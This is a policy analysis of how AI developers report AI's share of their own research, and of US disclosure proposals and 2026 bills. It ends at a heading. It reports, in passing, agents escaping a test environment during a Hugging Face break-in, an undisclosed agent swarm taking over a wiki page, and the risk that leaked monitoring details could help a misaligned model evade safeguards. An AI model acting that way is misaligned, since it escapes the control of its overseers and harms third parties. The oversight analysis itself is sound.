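Anthropic's figures for how much of its code Claude writes depend on which code it counts. In June, Anthropic said that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May. Its leaders had been saying 90% or more, but their figures included scripts and experimental code that never reaches the main codebase. The 80% figure is conservative, because Anthropic's software fails to credit Claude with some of the code it wrote, and some of the code not credited to Claude is auto-generated.

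The company said that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Elsewhere in the same post, it compared the present with 2021–2025. Output per engineer was flat until 2024 and then rose, so the 2021–2025 baseline is higher and should give a lower multiple.

Anthropic called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Some of the new code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. Those four years count as time saved only if Anthropic would otherwise have assigned someone to the job.

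Anthropic's staff survey avoids this problem by asking about projects that people would have been working on anyway. In March, the company asked 130 people from its research teams how much they produced on such projects with Mythos Preview, compared with having no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because METR had found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

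Charnock and colleagues describe the fourfold uplift as a mean, but Anthropic calls it a median in its June post. If five people answered 2, 3, 4, 5 and 20, the median would be 4 and the mean 6.8.

It is also unclear what "four times" means. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers one strict interpretation, in which AI is as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee do everything four times faster, including meetings and thinking. The post calls this very unlikely. In its own survey in May, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and about the value of the work to the respondent's team. An engineer might finish tasks four times as fast and still produce much less than four times the value, if many of the extra tasks hardly matter.

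Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that by November Anthropic's staff were informally reporting an uplift of about 12 times from internal models. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment of Anthropic, thinks this is plausible. On her rough estimate, doubling the overall pace of progress might take a tenfold gain in researchers' productivity, because labour is only one input and faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. In July Kwa, also at METR, had put the productivity gain at about 2.5 times. Newer models may explain some of the gap, but much of it seems to come from Cotra's and Kwa's different assumptions, and another staff survey would not show which are right.

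Anthropic was more careful when it tested Claude's research judgement. It found 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked them what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. Anthropic then ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a good choice, and the models' suggestions were preferred only about 20% of the time. Without the second result, readers might have concluded that Claude had better judgement than Anthropic's researchers.

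### Figures that look comparable

A government that put the two companies' disclosures side by side would find very few figures it could compare.

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's part in research | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | Claude led 26% of the work | One is running time, the other a rating of who led each task |
| Types of task | Tokens spent on each type | Level of automation of each type | Both use Epoch AI's work, but for different purposes |
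| Success | People intervened in over half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks | 76% success on the most open-ended tasks | OpenAI counts successes that needed intervention, and Anthropic excludes sessions that needed correction |
| Output | Record number of experiments per researcher | Eight times as much code per engineer as in 2024 | More computing power allows more experiments, and AI may write longer code |
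| Effect on staff | Median use above $600 a day | Median self-reported uplift of four times | One is the price of an input, the other an opinion about output |

The companies' different definitions of success could produce very different success rates. If OpenAI's agents succeeded at 60% of tasks of a certain length, and people intervened in 55% of those successes, the rate might be only 27% under a rule like Anthropic's, which does not count sessions that needed correction as successes.

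Percentages close to 100 are of little use even within one company. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) describes a study by OpenAI and three universities that compared use of Codex and ChatGPT. Codex accounted for 99.8% of OpenAI employees' output tokens. Coding agents write much more text than chatbots, so the figure was almost certain to be high, and it can barely rise further.

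Comparing one company's figures over time is safer, as long as the company keeps the same definitions. OpenAI's ratio of agent time to human time would be informative if the company published it every quarter and noted when it changed models.

### The other developers

In January, Toner and colleagues wrote that the evidence on automated AI research depended almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have since improved the evidence, but only about their own research.

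Google DeepMind, like OpenAI and Anthropic, publishes scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, and SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, according to Charnock and colleagues. These scores show what a model could do in research but not how much Google's researchers rely on it. Charnock and colleagues take their examples of disclosures about actual use from OpenAI and Anthropic.

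Less is known about how much Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers use AI in their own research. Some widely discussed figures from these companies concern training, such as DeepSeek's budget for V3 and the compute xAI used for Grok 4. Neither figure measures how much of the research AI did. A company that publishes nothing on this is not necessarily using AI less, because a developer that has automated a great deal of its research may have the most to hide from competitors.

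The two most open companies may not be typical. Anthropic's 26% may be high or low for the industry, and a government can't tell which without comparable answers from the other companies.

### Reasons to overstate and to understate

Both companies want investors and customers to believe that their AI is extremely useful. Tom's Hardware pointed out that Anthropic's June figures were unaudited and appeared days after the company filed to go public. OpenAI reused its figure of 3.1 agent-workdays in an essay for businesses, in a passage about how more capable AI expands what customers can afford to do. Readers could easily take this to mean that agents now do three times as much research as people. A company whose researchers can spend thousands of dollars a day on agents may also attract recruits.

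Anthropic also has a political reason to emphasise speed. It published the 26% estimate while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI, and rapid automation is one of the main arguments for a slowdown. That doesn't make the estimate wrong, but a company worried about AI, like one trying to sell it, may exaggerate to persuade people that the technology is moving fast.

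Selective reporting is probably a bigger problem than false numbers. In a note on measuring AI's contribution to research, METR (2026) warned that reports of such contributions are biased towards successes. Companies can also leave out awkward events. Fortune (2026) reported that evidence emerged, around the time OpenAI published its September figures, that a swarm of the company's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company had not disclosed it.

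But competition discourages companies from publishing evidence, especially evidence that reveals a lot about how to speed up research. When METR assessed Anthropic in the autumn, Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

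Fear of regulation, or of a company's own commitments, is another reason for restraint. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". To meet it, Cotra explains, the company must see or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Anthropic's public statement in August that it had not yet reached a doubling was cautious in this way, but Brinsa notes in the company's favour that it thought its private estimate of just under two was more likely too high than too low.

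By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The statement appeared in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already met it. Newer models may partly explain the change in wording since August. But investors can sue over a misleading S-1, so a company has good reason to mention an uncomfortable possibility there that it might leave out of a blog post.

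The companies' caveats mostly warn against reading too much into large numbers. OpenAI said that the overall pace of progress probably would not rise as fast as its measures of agent use, and that researchers would spend more of their effort on tasks AI cannot do. Anthropic made similar points about code and the staff survey. These warnings are credible because they make the companies look less impressive, but officials should expect advertisements and headlines to give the figures without them.

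In its policy blueprint, OpenAI also argued that the law should require it and other companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. For now, it promises to keep publishing but to change its approach as its methods improve. A company that is free to change its methods can produce better figures, but it can also quietly drop a figure that has started to look bad.

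## What a regular report to government would contain

Regular reports to government would make it harder for companies to leave out awkward figures, because officials would set the questions and the dates. In 2026 three groups proposed in some detail what developers should disclose about their internal use of AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants compulsory, confidential filings built around a few numbers. Charnock and colleagues propose a longer list of questions, which companies would answer partly in public. The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants companies to publish more than the other two do, but would leave most of it voluntary.

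### Filings modelled on securities reports

Under ARI's blueprint of August 2026, a covered developer would file a report on the automation of its AI research every quarter, and again within four business days of discovering a material change. The blueprint adapts Form 10-Q and Form 8-K, which publicly traded American companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Tech Policy Press' *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure* explains that companies file the 10-Q every quarter and the 8-K when something important happens between regular reports.

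ARI's blueprint deals with most dangers through safety frameworks and inspections, but it gives three reasons for adding reports on research automation. First, faster research could bring on all the other dangers sooner, perhaps before officials have revised their standards. Second, people check less of the work as automation grows, so the reports should start early. Third, companies are now gathering evidence on whether automation leads to runaway progress or stalls, and they have reasons to keep it private.

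The central figure in each filing would be the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work, in each of four categories of research. Congress would write the categories into law, while the regulator would decide the subcategories, measurement rules and deadlines. ARI expects broad categories to stay useful even if companies start building AI in a very different way. The August blueprint names only one of the four, "safety, evaluation, and oversight". Whoever drafts the law will have to choose the other three carefully, because a single category for all remaining research, for example, would hide a shift from writing code to choosing experiments.

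ARI prefers figures that an auditor can check against a company's records. Developers could add their own estimates, such as how many hours researchers would have needed to do the same work, but only as a supplement. This seems sensible because estimates of productivity uplift vary widely. Deciding what counts as autonomous is harder. If a single human intervention made a task non-autonomous, the figure would exclude over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

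Each filing would also give the share of autonomous outputs that a person examined, and describe human review against a test of meaningful oversight. The test has four main conditions:

- people can intervene, and do, before the AI's work feeds into other research;
- the volume and speed of the work still allow a supervisor to assess each separate action properly;
- the supervisor has enough information and resources to verify that the system is safe;
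- the review rules keep people in real control of decisions the AI makes on its own.

A developer with thousands of agents probably cannot meet the second condition if it is taken literally. ARI seems to expect this, since it also asks what share of the work people sample. If every developer failed the condition from the first quarter, officials would learn little from a yes-or-no answer and more by asking how far each company fell short.

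The filings would be confidential, and exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records, would protect any trade secrets in them. ARI would require public summaries only for the safety category, which it considers less commercially sensitive and more useful to the public. The government would also publish an annual report combining the companies' data.

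ARI proposes penalties for developers that knowingly make false statements or fail to keep the required records, but it does not suggest amounts. Companies that correct their own mistakes in good faith would be protected, and none would be penalised for a truthful disclosure alone. These rules are more forgiving than California's, which penalise a missing summary as well as a false one. ARI's passage on penalties does not mention late or missing filings, which seems an oversight in a scheme with a four-day deadline.

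Developers would have to submit these filings on automation whether or not anything had gone wrong. A separate part of the plan would require them to promptly report cyber incidents like those at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Rocco notes in ARI's press release, *Americans for Responsible Innovation Releases Framework for Federal AI Governance*, that the group released the blueprint after those incidents.

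ARI was still promoting the idea in late October. *AI Disclosure Proposal Targets How Models Help Build Their Successors* (PYMNTS, 2026) described a proposal for major developers to disclose whether, and how extensively, they use their own AI to develop new models. The proposal came as a task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with developers, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Clayton formerly chaired the SEC, so he will know the approach ARI has borrowed.

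### Fifteen questions about internal models

Charnock and colleagues focus on the models a company uses for what they call privileged tasks, which shape its research or core systems, such as making training data, evaluating other models and doing safety research. They list 15 example disclosures about these models.

| Category | What the developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How its internal models are related to its public ones, how their abilities differ, their scores on benchmarks relevant to AI research, and their share of internal inference |
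| Usage | What tasks the models do, how long they work without human steering, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews |
| Safety mitigations | What safeguards it has, how it has tried to defeat them, and how the models score on tests for misaligned behaviour and ease of monitoring |
| Governance | Prohibited uses, rules for staff, worrying behaviours it watches for and its planned responses, how it updates its practices, and roughly how many employees have access |

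Several of these go beyond ARI's filings. If a company disclosed that an internal model was a fine-tuned version of a public one, officials could infer what safety training it had probably received and trace which models had influenced later ones. Knowing how many people can use a powerful internal model, and how senior they are, would help officials judge the risk from insiders.

The question about inference is flawed because Charnock and colleagues' definition of internal models includes those the company sells. A developer whose researchers used only a commercial model would therefore report that 100% of its internal inference went to internal models, even though it had nothing hidden. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the figure as a comparison between internal and public models. That comparison would be more informative, but it would require a narrower definition that excludes models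 the company sells, which they reject.

Companies might not answer all 15 questions, so Charnock and colleagues pick four that they think would bring large benefits and burden companies little. These cover the worrying behaviours a company monitors and its planned responses, the gap in abilities between its internal and public models, its safeguards, and the share of training changes that experts review. Charnock and colleagues looked for questions that companies could easily answer, and they defend their choices partly by arguing that companies already disclose similar things or soon must. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* lists four candidates for confidential reports, including how a company divides its computing power and AI's role in major decisions, but none of them matches these four questions. A government that asked only these four would learn about safeguards and the capability gap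 but not how much of the research AI does.

They would rather companies write a separate report than add a chapter to each model's system card, because a company may use a model in its research for months without releasing anything. The report would be due every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of its internal models changed significantly. They suggest borrowing a trigger from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, under which a company updates its report when something invalidates its earlier case that its internal use is safe. The length would depend on how much the risk had grown, and if it had grown little, the company could mostly reaffirm its previous report. The company would still report any new privileged use, even if it thought its safety case covered that use.

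### Publishing instead of filing

In a July 2026 letter, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI development. In response, IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) proposes how pacing could work. Experts would specify which kinds of automated research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If research crossed a threshold, companies would have incentives to move chips and staff to safety work, protecting society, or spreading existing AI to more users. Applying these thresholds would require regular data from inside the companies.

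IFP wants information in five categories: general AI capabilities and the science behind them; capabilities relevant to AI research; each company's research automation; its management of the risks, along with any incidents; and the documents that describe the values and rules it trains its models to follow.

The third category contains the most revealing figures. Companies would compare the computing power they use for AI-designed experiments with the amount they use for human-designed ones. This would help show whether AI was starting to choose research directions, which a count of AI-written code cannot show. The two kinds of experiment could be hard to tell apart, though. If a researcher asks an agent for 20 ideas and runs three of them, either could be credited with the design.

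IFP would also have companies report how quickly their models were improving and break down the causes, such as more computing power, better data and better algorithms. Of the items in the three designs, this comes closest to measuring the research speedup. ARI's measures show how much work AI does and how much of it people check, but a company could double its automated work without progressing faster.

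IFP generally prefers public disclosure, so that outside experts can study the trends and publish their own projections. But the legal duty it supports would cover only the last two categories. It hopes employees will press their leaders to publish the rest, directly and through industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum. Companies could therefore most easily withhold the figures a government would most want to compare.

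### A quarter in which the figures jump

Suppose ARI's scheme is in force in 2027 and covers the developer of Kestrel, the hypothetical unreleased model whose 10,000 copies write training code and run experiments. The second quarter looks exactly like the first until 10 May, when the developer installs a better version of Kestrel that does twice as many tasks a day and can change the main training code without human approval.

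| Measure | First quarter | From 10 May | Second-quarter average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of compute on autonomous work: safety, evaluation and oversight | 30% | 37% | 34% |
| Share of compute on autonomous work: all other research | 20% | 48% | 36% |
| Autonomous outputs a day | 200,000 | 400,000 | 314,000 |
| Share of outputs that a person examines | 10% | 5% | 6.4% |
| Hours researchers would have needed, per day (company's estimate) | 100,000 | 200,000 | 157,000 |

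The last column averages 39 days at the old level and 52 at the new one. For research outside the safety category,

(39 × 20% + 52 × 48%) / 91 = 36%.

The developer discovers the jump when it compiles its figures on Tuesday 25 May. The four-day report is due on Tuesday 1 June, because Monday is a public holiday. Without it, officials would have heard nothing until 30 July, if quarterly filings are due 30 days after the quarter ends, and the quarterly average of 36% would have understated the current level. Charnock and colleagues suggest averaging inference figures over only the last month before a report. That method would give the full 48% here, but it would miss a spike that began and ended in April.

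The deadline depends heavily on whether it runs from the change or from its discovery. ARI's text uses discovery, but its summary table uses the change, which would make the report due on 14 May, before the developer had noticed anything. Counting from discovery is fairer, but it gives companies an incentive not to look for changes. Requiring developers to calculate their figures every week would remove most of that incentive.

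The report would give the new figures and any response they triggered under the developer's safety framework. Suppose the framework requires human approval for all changes to the training code whenever autonomous work uses more than 40% of the computing power in any category. The developer would then have to restore the approvals it removed on 10 May and say so in the report.

Officials would also want to know how employees review outputs. If 500 employees each spend two hours a day reviewing a total of 20,000 outputs, they have three minutes per output. They had no more time in the first quarter, when the reported share was 10% rather than 5%. The fall is a reason for concern, but the developer had probably failed the second condition of the oversight test already.

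Suppose the share of computing power used for autonomous work had instead risen by two percentage points a week. It would have taken 14 weeks to go from 20% to 48%, and the developer could have argued that nothing material happened in any single week. ARI leaves "material" undefined. In US securities law, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, and courts have applied that test for decades. Reports on AI research have no equivalent test. A numerical trigger, such as a rise of ten points since the last filing, would have required a report after five weeks.

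Charnock and colleagues' proposal would also require the developer to report the 10 May change early, though it sets no deadline in days. IFP's proposal would legally require the developer to report the jump only if it led to an incident or if the developer had to disclose it as part of its risk management.

### Trade secrets and public scrutiny

ARI copies the forms and timetable of securities reports, but only officials and the examiners they appoint would see most of what developers filed under it. Form 10-Q is public, so investors, analysts and journalists look for weak points in it, and shareholders can sue over false statements. Outsiders have found many of the problems with OpenAI's and Anthropic's published figures, and an agency that receives confidential figures will need staff who can do the same work.

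The companies object mainly that wider readership would expose trade secrets. IFP replies that the leading American and Chinese companies probably already know most of the industry's technical metrics. It considers each company's automation important enough to the public to justify disclosure despite commercial concerns, except for new breakthroughs that foreign companies lack.

The first reply works for general scientific knowledge, but not for figures specific to one company. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment suggest that companies will guard such figures closely. Anthropic may be too cautious, but a voluntary system depends on its agreement.

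Charnock and colleagues would publish only summaries, and they suggest ways to keep sensitive details from competitors. A company could tell regulators immediately how a new internal model relates to its public ones, and publish this after a short delay. It could also publish broad or normalised figures for computing power, to conceal the size of its operation.

Combined figures can reveal secrets too if only a few companies report. Suppose three developers file and the government publishes their average share of computing power on autonomous work, 30%. A developer whose own share is 20% can work out that the other two average

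(3 × 30% − 20%) / 2 = 35%.

Officials could instead publish a range, or delay publication until the figures were out of date. On balance, ARI's confidential approach seems right for company-level figures, because developers would otherwise strongly resist sharing them. IFP's open approach suits general findings about how AI improves, because researchers everywhere could check and use them.

### Stolen filings and a faster race

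A government archive of reports from every leading developer would attract spies. Critics of Biden's order raised a similar worry about its list of computing clusters. Charnock and colleagues distinguish the methods a company uses to shape a model's behaviour, which would seldom help an attacker, from specific safeguards, such as the design of its monitoring. Details of those safeguards could help attackers, or a misaligned model, get around them. Charnock and colleagues would keep such details out of public reports and send them to regulators through the secure systems that auditors already use.

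Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find weaknesses that a company has missed. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

ARI reduces the danger by requesting relatively little information. Someone who stole the Kestrel filing would learn that people examined 5% of the model's outputs. That would help an attacker, but the filing wouldn't show which 5% they examined. The detailed records would stay with the developer, where examiners could consult them. A regulator that collected full answers to all 15 of Charnock and colleagues' questions would have much more to protect.

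Published figures could also make companies race. If Kestrel's developer revealed its jump from 20% to 48%, competitors might cut back on human review to keep up. Charnock and colleagues would give such figures only to regulators, or to evaluators bound by confidentiality agreements, and consider the remaining risk minimal. Their assessment is convincing for confidential filings but less so for the company-by-company breakdown of computing power that IFP wants published, although OpenAI and Anthropic already put some pressure on competitors by publishing their own impressive figures.

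### Cost, haste and fear of the answers

Charnock and colleagues do not estimate what the reports would cost. They expect most of the work to come at the start, when a company lists its internal models and sets up its procedures. After that, it could reuse test results, system cards and the summaries it already sends to California.

By the Commerce Department's estimates, its abandoned 2024 rule would have taken each company about 330 hours a year. If ARI's filings took ten times as long and each hour cost $150, the total would be about $500,000 a year. That is 0.5% of the $100 million that even the smallest covered developer spends on training.

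The four-day reports would be more disruptive. In Ball's cautious scenario, noticeably better models arrive every one or two months, so a developer might have to file six to 12 of these reports a year on top of the quarterly ones. Charnock and colleagues worry that companies would rush such reports or get them wrong.

They also warn that a company may avoid examining its own practices if it has to disclose what it finds. ARI's promise not to punish truthful disclosures should help, but a filing could still lead to stricter reporting duties or count as evidence that a developer had broken its own safety framework. Companies would therefore still have a reason to let lawyers choose the wording. Measures such as the share of computing power leave them less room to do so.

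### Reports that say nothing

Securities filings also give reason to doubt that regular reports will contain much. According to Tech Policy Press, listed companies "disclose only platitudes". Kestrel's developer could write in both quarters that it uses AI widely in research, subject to appropriate human oversight. Officials could not tell from this that the share of autonomous work had more than doubled in between.

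Fixed measures are the best defence against vague answers. Only about a third of Charnock and colleagues' 15 questions call for a number, and of their four priorities only the one on expert review does. A developer could answer the others with careful generalities. ARI's filings would be harder to fill with empty text, though a company could still raise its review rate by having staff approve outputs without reading them. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief, argues that standardised AI disclosures could build trust in AI much as financial disclosure standards helped build strong securities markets. Strauss and colleagues are working towards "Generally Accepted AI Management Principles", a name that echoes the accounting rules that make companies' profits comparable. AI reporting would need similar agreement on terms such as "autonomous"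 before officials could compare developers.

Enforcement can help too. Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reports that the SEC's enforcement chief says its lawyers are looking for companies that fail to properly disclose their use of AI. But ARI would penalise only statements that a developer knew to be false, which vague statements rarely are. The regulator would have more influence by setting the measurement rules.

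Securities law sometimes leads companies to make frank statements. Anthropic's warning to investors that it might soon meet its threshold for accelerated progress was informative partly because the warning was new. If every developer put the same warning in every quarterly filing, officials could not tell from it when a threshold was close.

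## Federal bills and executive action in 2026

No federal law yet makes developers report regularly on what their models do inside the company. In 2026, members of both parties drafted several bills that would require this. The first, in June, relied mostly on published safety frameworks and audits. By December, one group of representatives wanted to let the government limit how fast a company's models improve. President Trump kept federal review of frontier models voluntary, at least officially.

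### A draft that would have suspended the state laws

On 4 June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft's rules for frontier models borrowed heavily from the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Large developers would publish a safety framework, and all frontier developers would report critical safety incidents to the director of CAISI. Private firms licensed by CAISI would audit the large developers twice a year, or whenever the director asked.

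The LessWrong post *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* puts the threshold at roughly 10^26 operations of training compute and more than $500 million in annual revenue. Roll Call reported that the frameworks had to cover risks from internal use and that violations could cost a company up to $1 million a day.

In exchange, the draft would have suspended for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development of" an AI model, defining development as whatever a developer does before deploying the model. The suspension would have covered state rules on unreleased models, but not rules on deepfakes and chatbots, which concern products. California would probably have stopped receiving the quarterly summaries it already gets, and New York could not have used its power to add questions about research automation. The federal duties would also have expired after three years.

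The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. LawAI, which published Bullock's analysis of the 2024 reporting rule, argued that the draft would do more harm than good because it would override state laws. Some Republicans, including Chip Roy of Texas, also disliked the override, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

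### The FRONTIER Act's three-monthly summary

Seven weeks later, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the frontier provisions as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, called the FRONTIER Act (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026, text of 22 July) divides developers into tiers. A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. It is "large" if, over the previous 36 months, it also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. California's law exempts a well-funded laboratory with revenue below $500 million a year, but the FRONTIER Act would cover the same laboratory once its sales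 averaged about $17 million a year. A company with no sales would still not have the duties of a large developer, because the bill requires both the revenue and the spending.

Every three months, a large developer would send a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The developer could propose a different schedule, subject to the Under Secretary's approval. State attorneys general could also choose to receive the summaries, whereas California keeps the summaries it receives within the state's emergency services office.

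The bill would also be stricter than the state laws in two ways. A company's framework would have to explain how it decides whether to use a model internally, and the bill drops the state laws' qualifier "extensively", which Kwon and Casper criticised as vague. Theft of a model's weights, or loss of control of the model, would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt. Under the bill, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in within 72 hours, since agents that escape a test environment seem to fit "loss of control", though the bill doesn't define the term.

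A large developer would have to register with the government to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model, even if it never released one. The registration would contain only names, addresses, owners and contacts. The penalty would be $10,000 a day for operating without registering and up to $1 million per violation per day for breaking the reporting rules.

Officials would not learn from any of this how much of a company's research AI does, because the summary, like California's, covers only catastrophic risk. The Under Secretary could make the summaries easier to compare by prescribing a format, but has no clear power to add subjects to them.

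The Under Secretary may raise the compute threshold but not lower it, even if more efficient training lets new developers reach the frontier with less compute than the threshold.

*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, presents the bill as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August, after the Hugging Face break-in, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pressed for a committee vote in September and wanted to add language on containing models.

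### Narrower bills on automation, incidents and disclosure

Of the federal bills, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act deals most directly with AI research automation, but it would also be the easiest for companies to ignore. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, introduced it in late August. According to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from Whitesides' office, CAISI would track how well AI systems can develop new models on their own and test for this ability before a model is deployed. CAISI's evaluators could also request a developer's internal figures on AI-driven development, including estimates of how much work AI completes without human review and the methods behind those estimates.

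The request for methods is a good idea because Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its research would mean little to an official who did not know how the company defined "led". But a company that disliked the evaluators' questions could decline to take part. Harrigan's office said that participation would stay voluntary and that the bill would create no new mandates, MeriTalk reported.

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June. The bill would give developers seven days from discovery to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department, which would pass the most serious on to congressional leaders within 48 hours, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Commerce would decide which models are covered. Because the deadline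 runs from the discovery of a capability, the government could learn of an unreleased model while only the developer's staff were using it. Ball and Kokotajlo proposed a similar rule in 2024 for disclosure to the public.

Senators Chris Coons and Brian Schatz, both Democrats, and Katie Britt and James Lankford, both Republicans, proposed a transparency bill on 24 September. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission would enforce the bill's disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. The commission usually polices deceptive business practices, so it is better suited to checking public statements, such as a claim about how much code AI writes, than confidential figures on unreleased models.

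### Three stronger bills at the end of the year

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. The draft text followed on 2 December, a day before Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, according to releases carried by Targeted News Service. By then, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the three bills in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, although overriding them had been a condition of Obernolte's bargain with Trahan in June.

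| Bill | Who is covered | What the government would receive | Sanction | Effect on state laws | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Mainly developers with a model above 10^26 FLOP and over $500 million in annual revenue | Incident reports and six-monthly audits, sent to CAISI | Up to $1 million a day | Suspends laws on AI development for three years | A discussion draft, whose frontier provisions became the FRONTIER Act |
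| FRONTIER Act, July text | Developers with a model above 10^26 FLOP, in tiers by revenue and spending | Internal-use summaries every three months and incident reports within 72 hours, sent to Commerce | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Aims at one national standard | Introduced on 23 July |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Frontier developers | Evaluations by independent organisations, overseen by Commerce | Power to block dangerous models | Leaves stronger laws in place | Backed by Trahan but not formally by Obernolte |
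| MONITOR Act | Developers of advanced models | Evaluations by independent organisations, before Commerce approves a release | Refusal of approval | Leaves stronger laws in place | Introduced on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier developers | Incident reports, and tests by government evaluators inside the company | Civil penalties and orders to block a model | Leaves stronger laws in place | Discussion draft of 2 December |

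The MONITOR Act would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. A release licence does little by itself about a model that a company keeps for its own researchers, and it might even give the company a reason to keep the model in-house for longer. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, had argued in September for independent monitors inside AI companies.

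The SAFE AI Act would deal with internal use more directly by having government evaluators work inside the companies and test models before internal deployment as well as before release. If the law had applied to Claude Mythos Preview, the government would have tested the model before Anthropic's staff began using it, instead of at some point in the following six weeks. On-site evaluators might also learn how researchers use a model without waiting for the company to describe it.

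### Limits on how fast models improve

Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE AI Act the first bill to deal directly with recursive self-improvement. Under the bill, CAISI could make companies "specify ... and adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to frontier model development. It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this power would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

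A limit on how fast capabilities grow would be hard to apply with today's measurements. If the limit had been twice the earlier pace, METR's central estimate for Anthropic would have been just inside it, but the margin of error would have reached well beyond it. A court would probably want firmer evidence before upholding a penalty.

A limit on inputs, such as the computing power used for autonomous research, would be easier to enforce because a company can count its chips. The limit would still need an agreed definition of "autonomous". Inputs are also a poor guide to results, because a company could stay within the limit and progress faster by using its chips more efficiently.

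Companies would apparently specify the bounds themselves, so the effect of the bounds would depend heavily on whether CAISI could reject one that was too generous. To judge whether a bound was too generous, CAISI would need regular figures on research automation and speedup. The power to set limits could therefore lead to reports that the other bills don't require.

#### The 18-month wait

The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the SAFE AI Act became law, but most of the Act's other measures would start 18 months after enactment. If the president signed it on 1 July 2027, those measures would apply from January 2029.

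If the time horizon of leading models kept doubling every four months, as on METR's original plot, it would double 4.5 times in 18 months and so grow by a factor of

2^4.5 ≈ 23.

On the current trend, if a model could complete one-day tasks 50% of the time when the law passed, its successors could complete tasks about a month long at the same rate by the time the evaluators arrived. The trend may not last, and it mostly concerns tasks with checkable answers. Even so, officials may most need information in the first 18 months. The emergency power would not provide it, because the Secretary can halt an internal model only if officials know it exists.

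Regulators need time to hire evaluators and write standards, but regular reports take less preparation, so Congress could require them earlier. Quarterly reports starting three months after enactment would give CAISI six sets of figures by the time it had to set its first limits.

All of these bills will lapse if they have not become law by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, and their sponsors would have to introduce them again. Democrats will then control Congress, which improves the chances of a strong bill. But a bill that Trump vetoes would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers, and the SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three December bills with a Republican sponsor.

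### What the developers proposed

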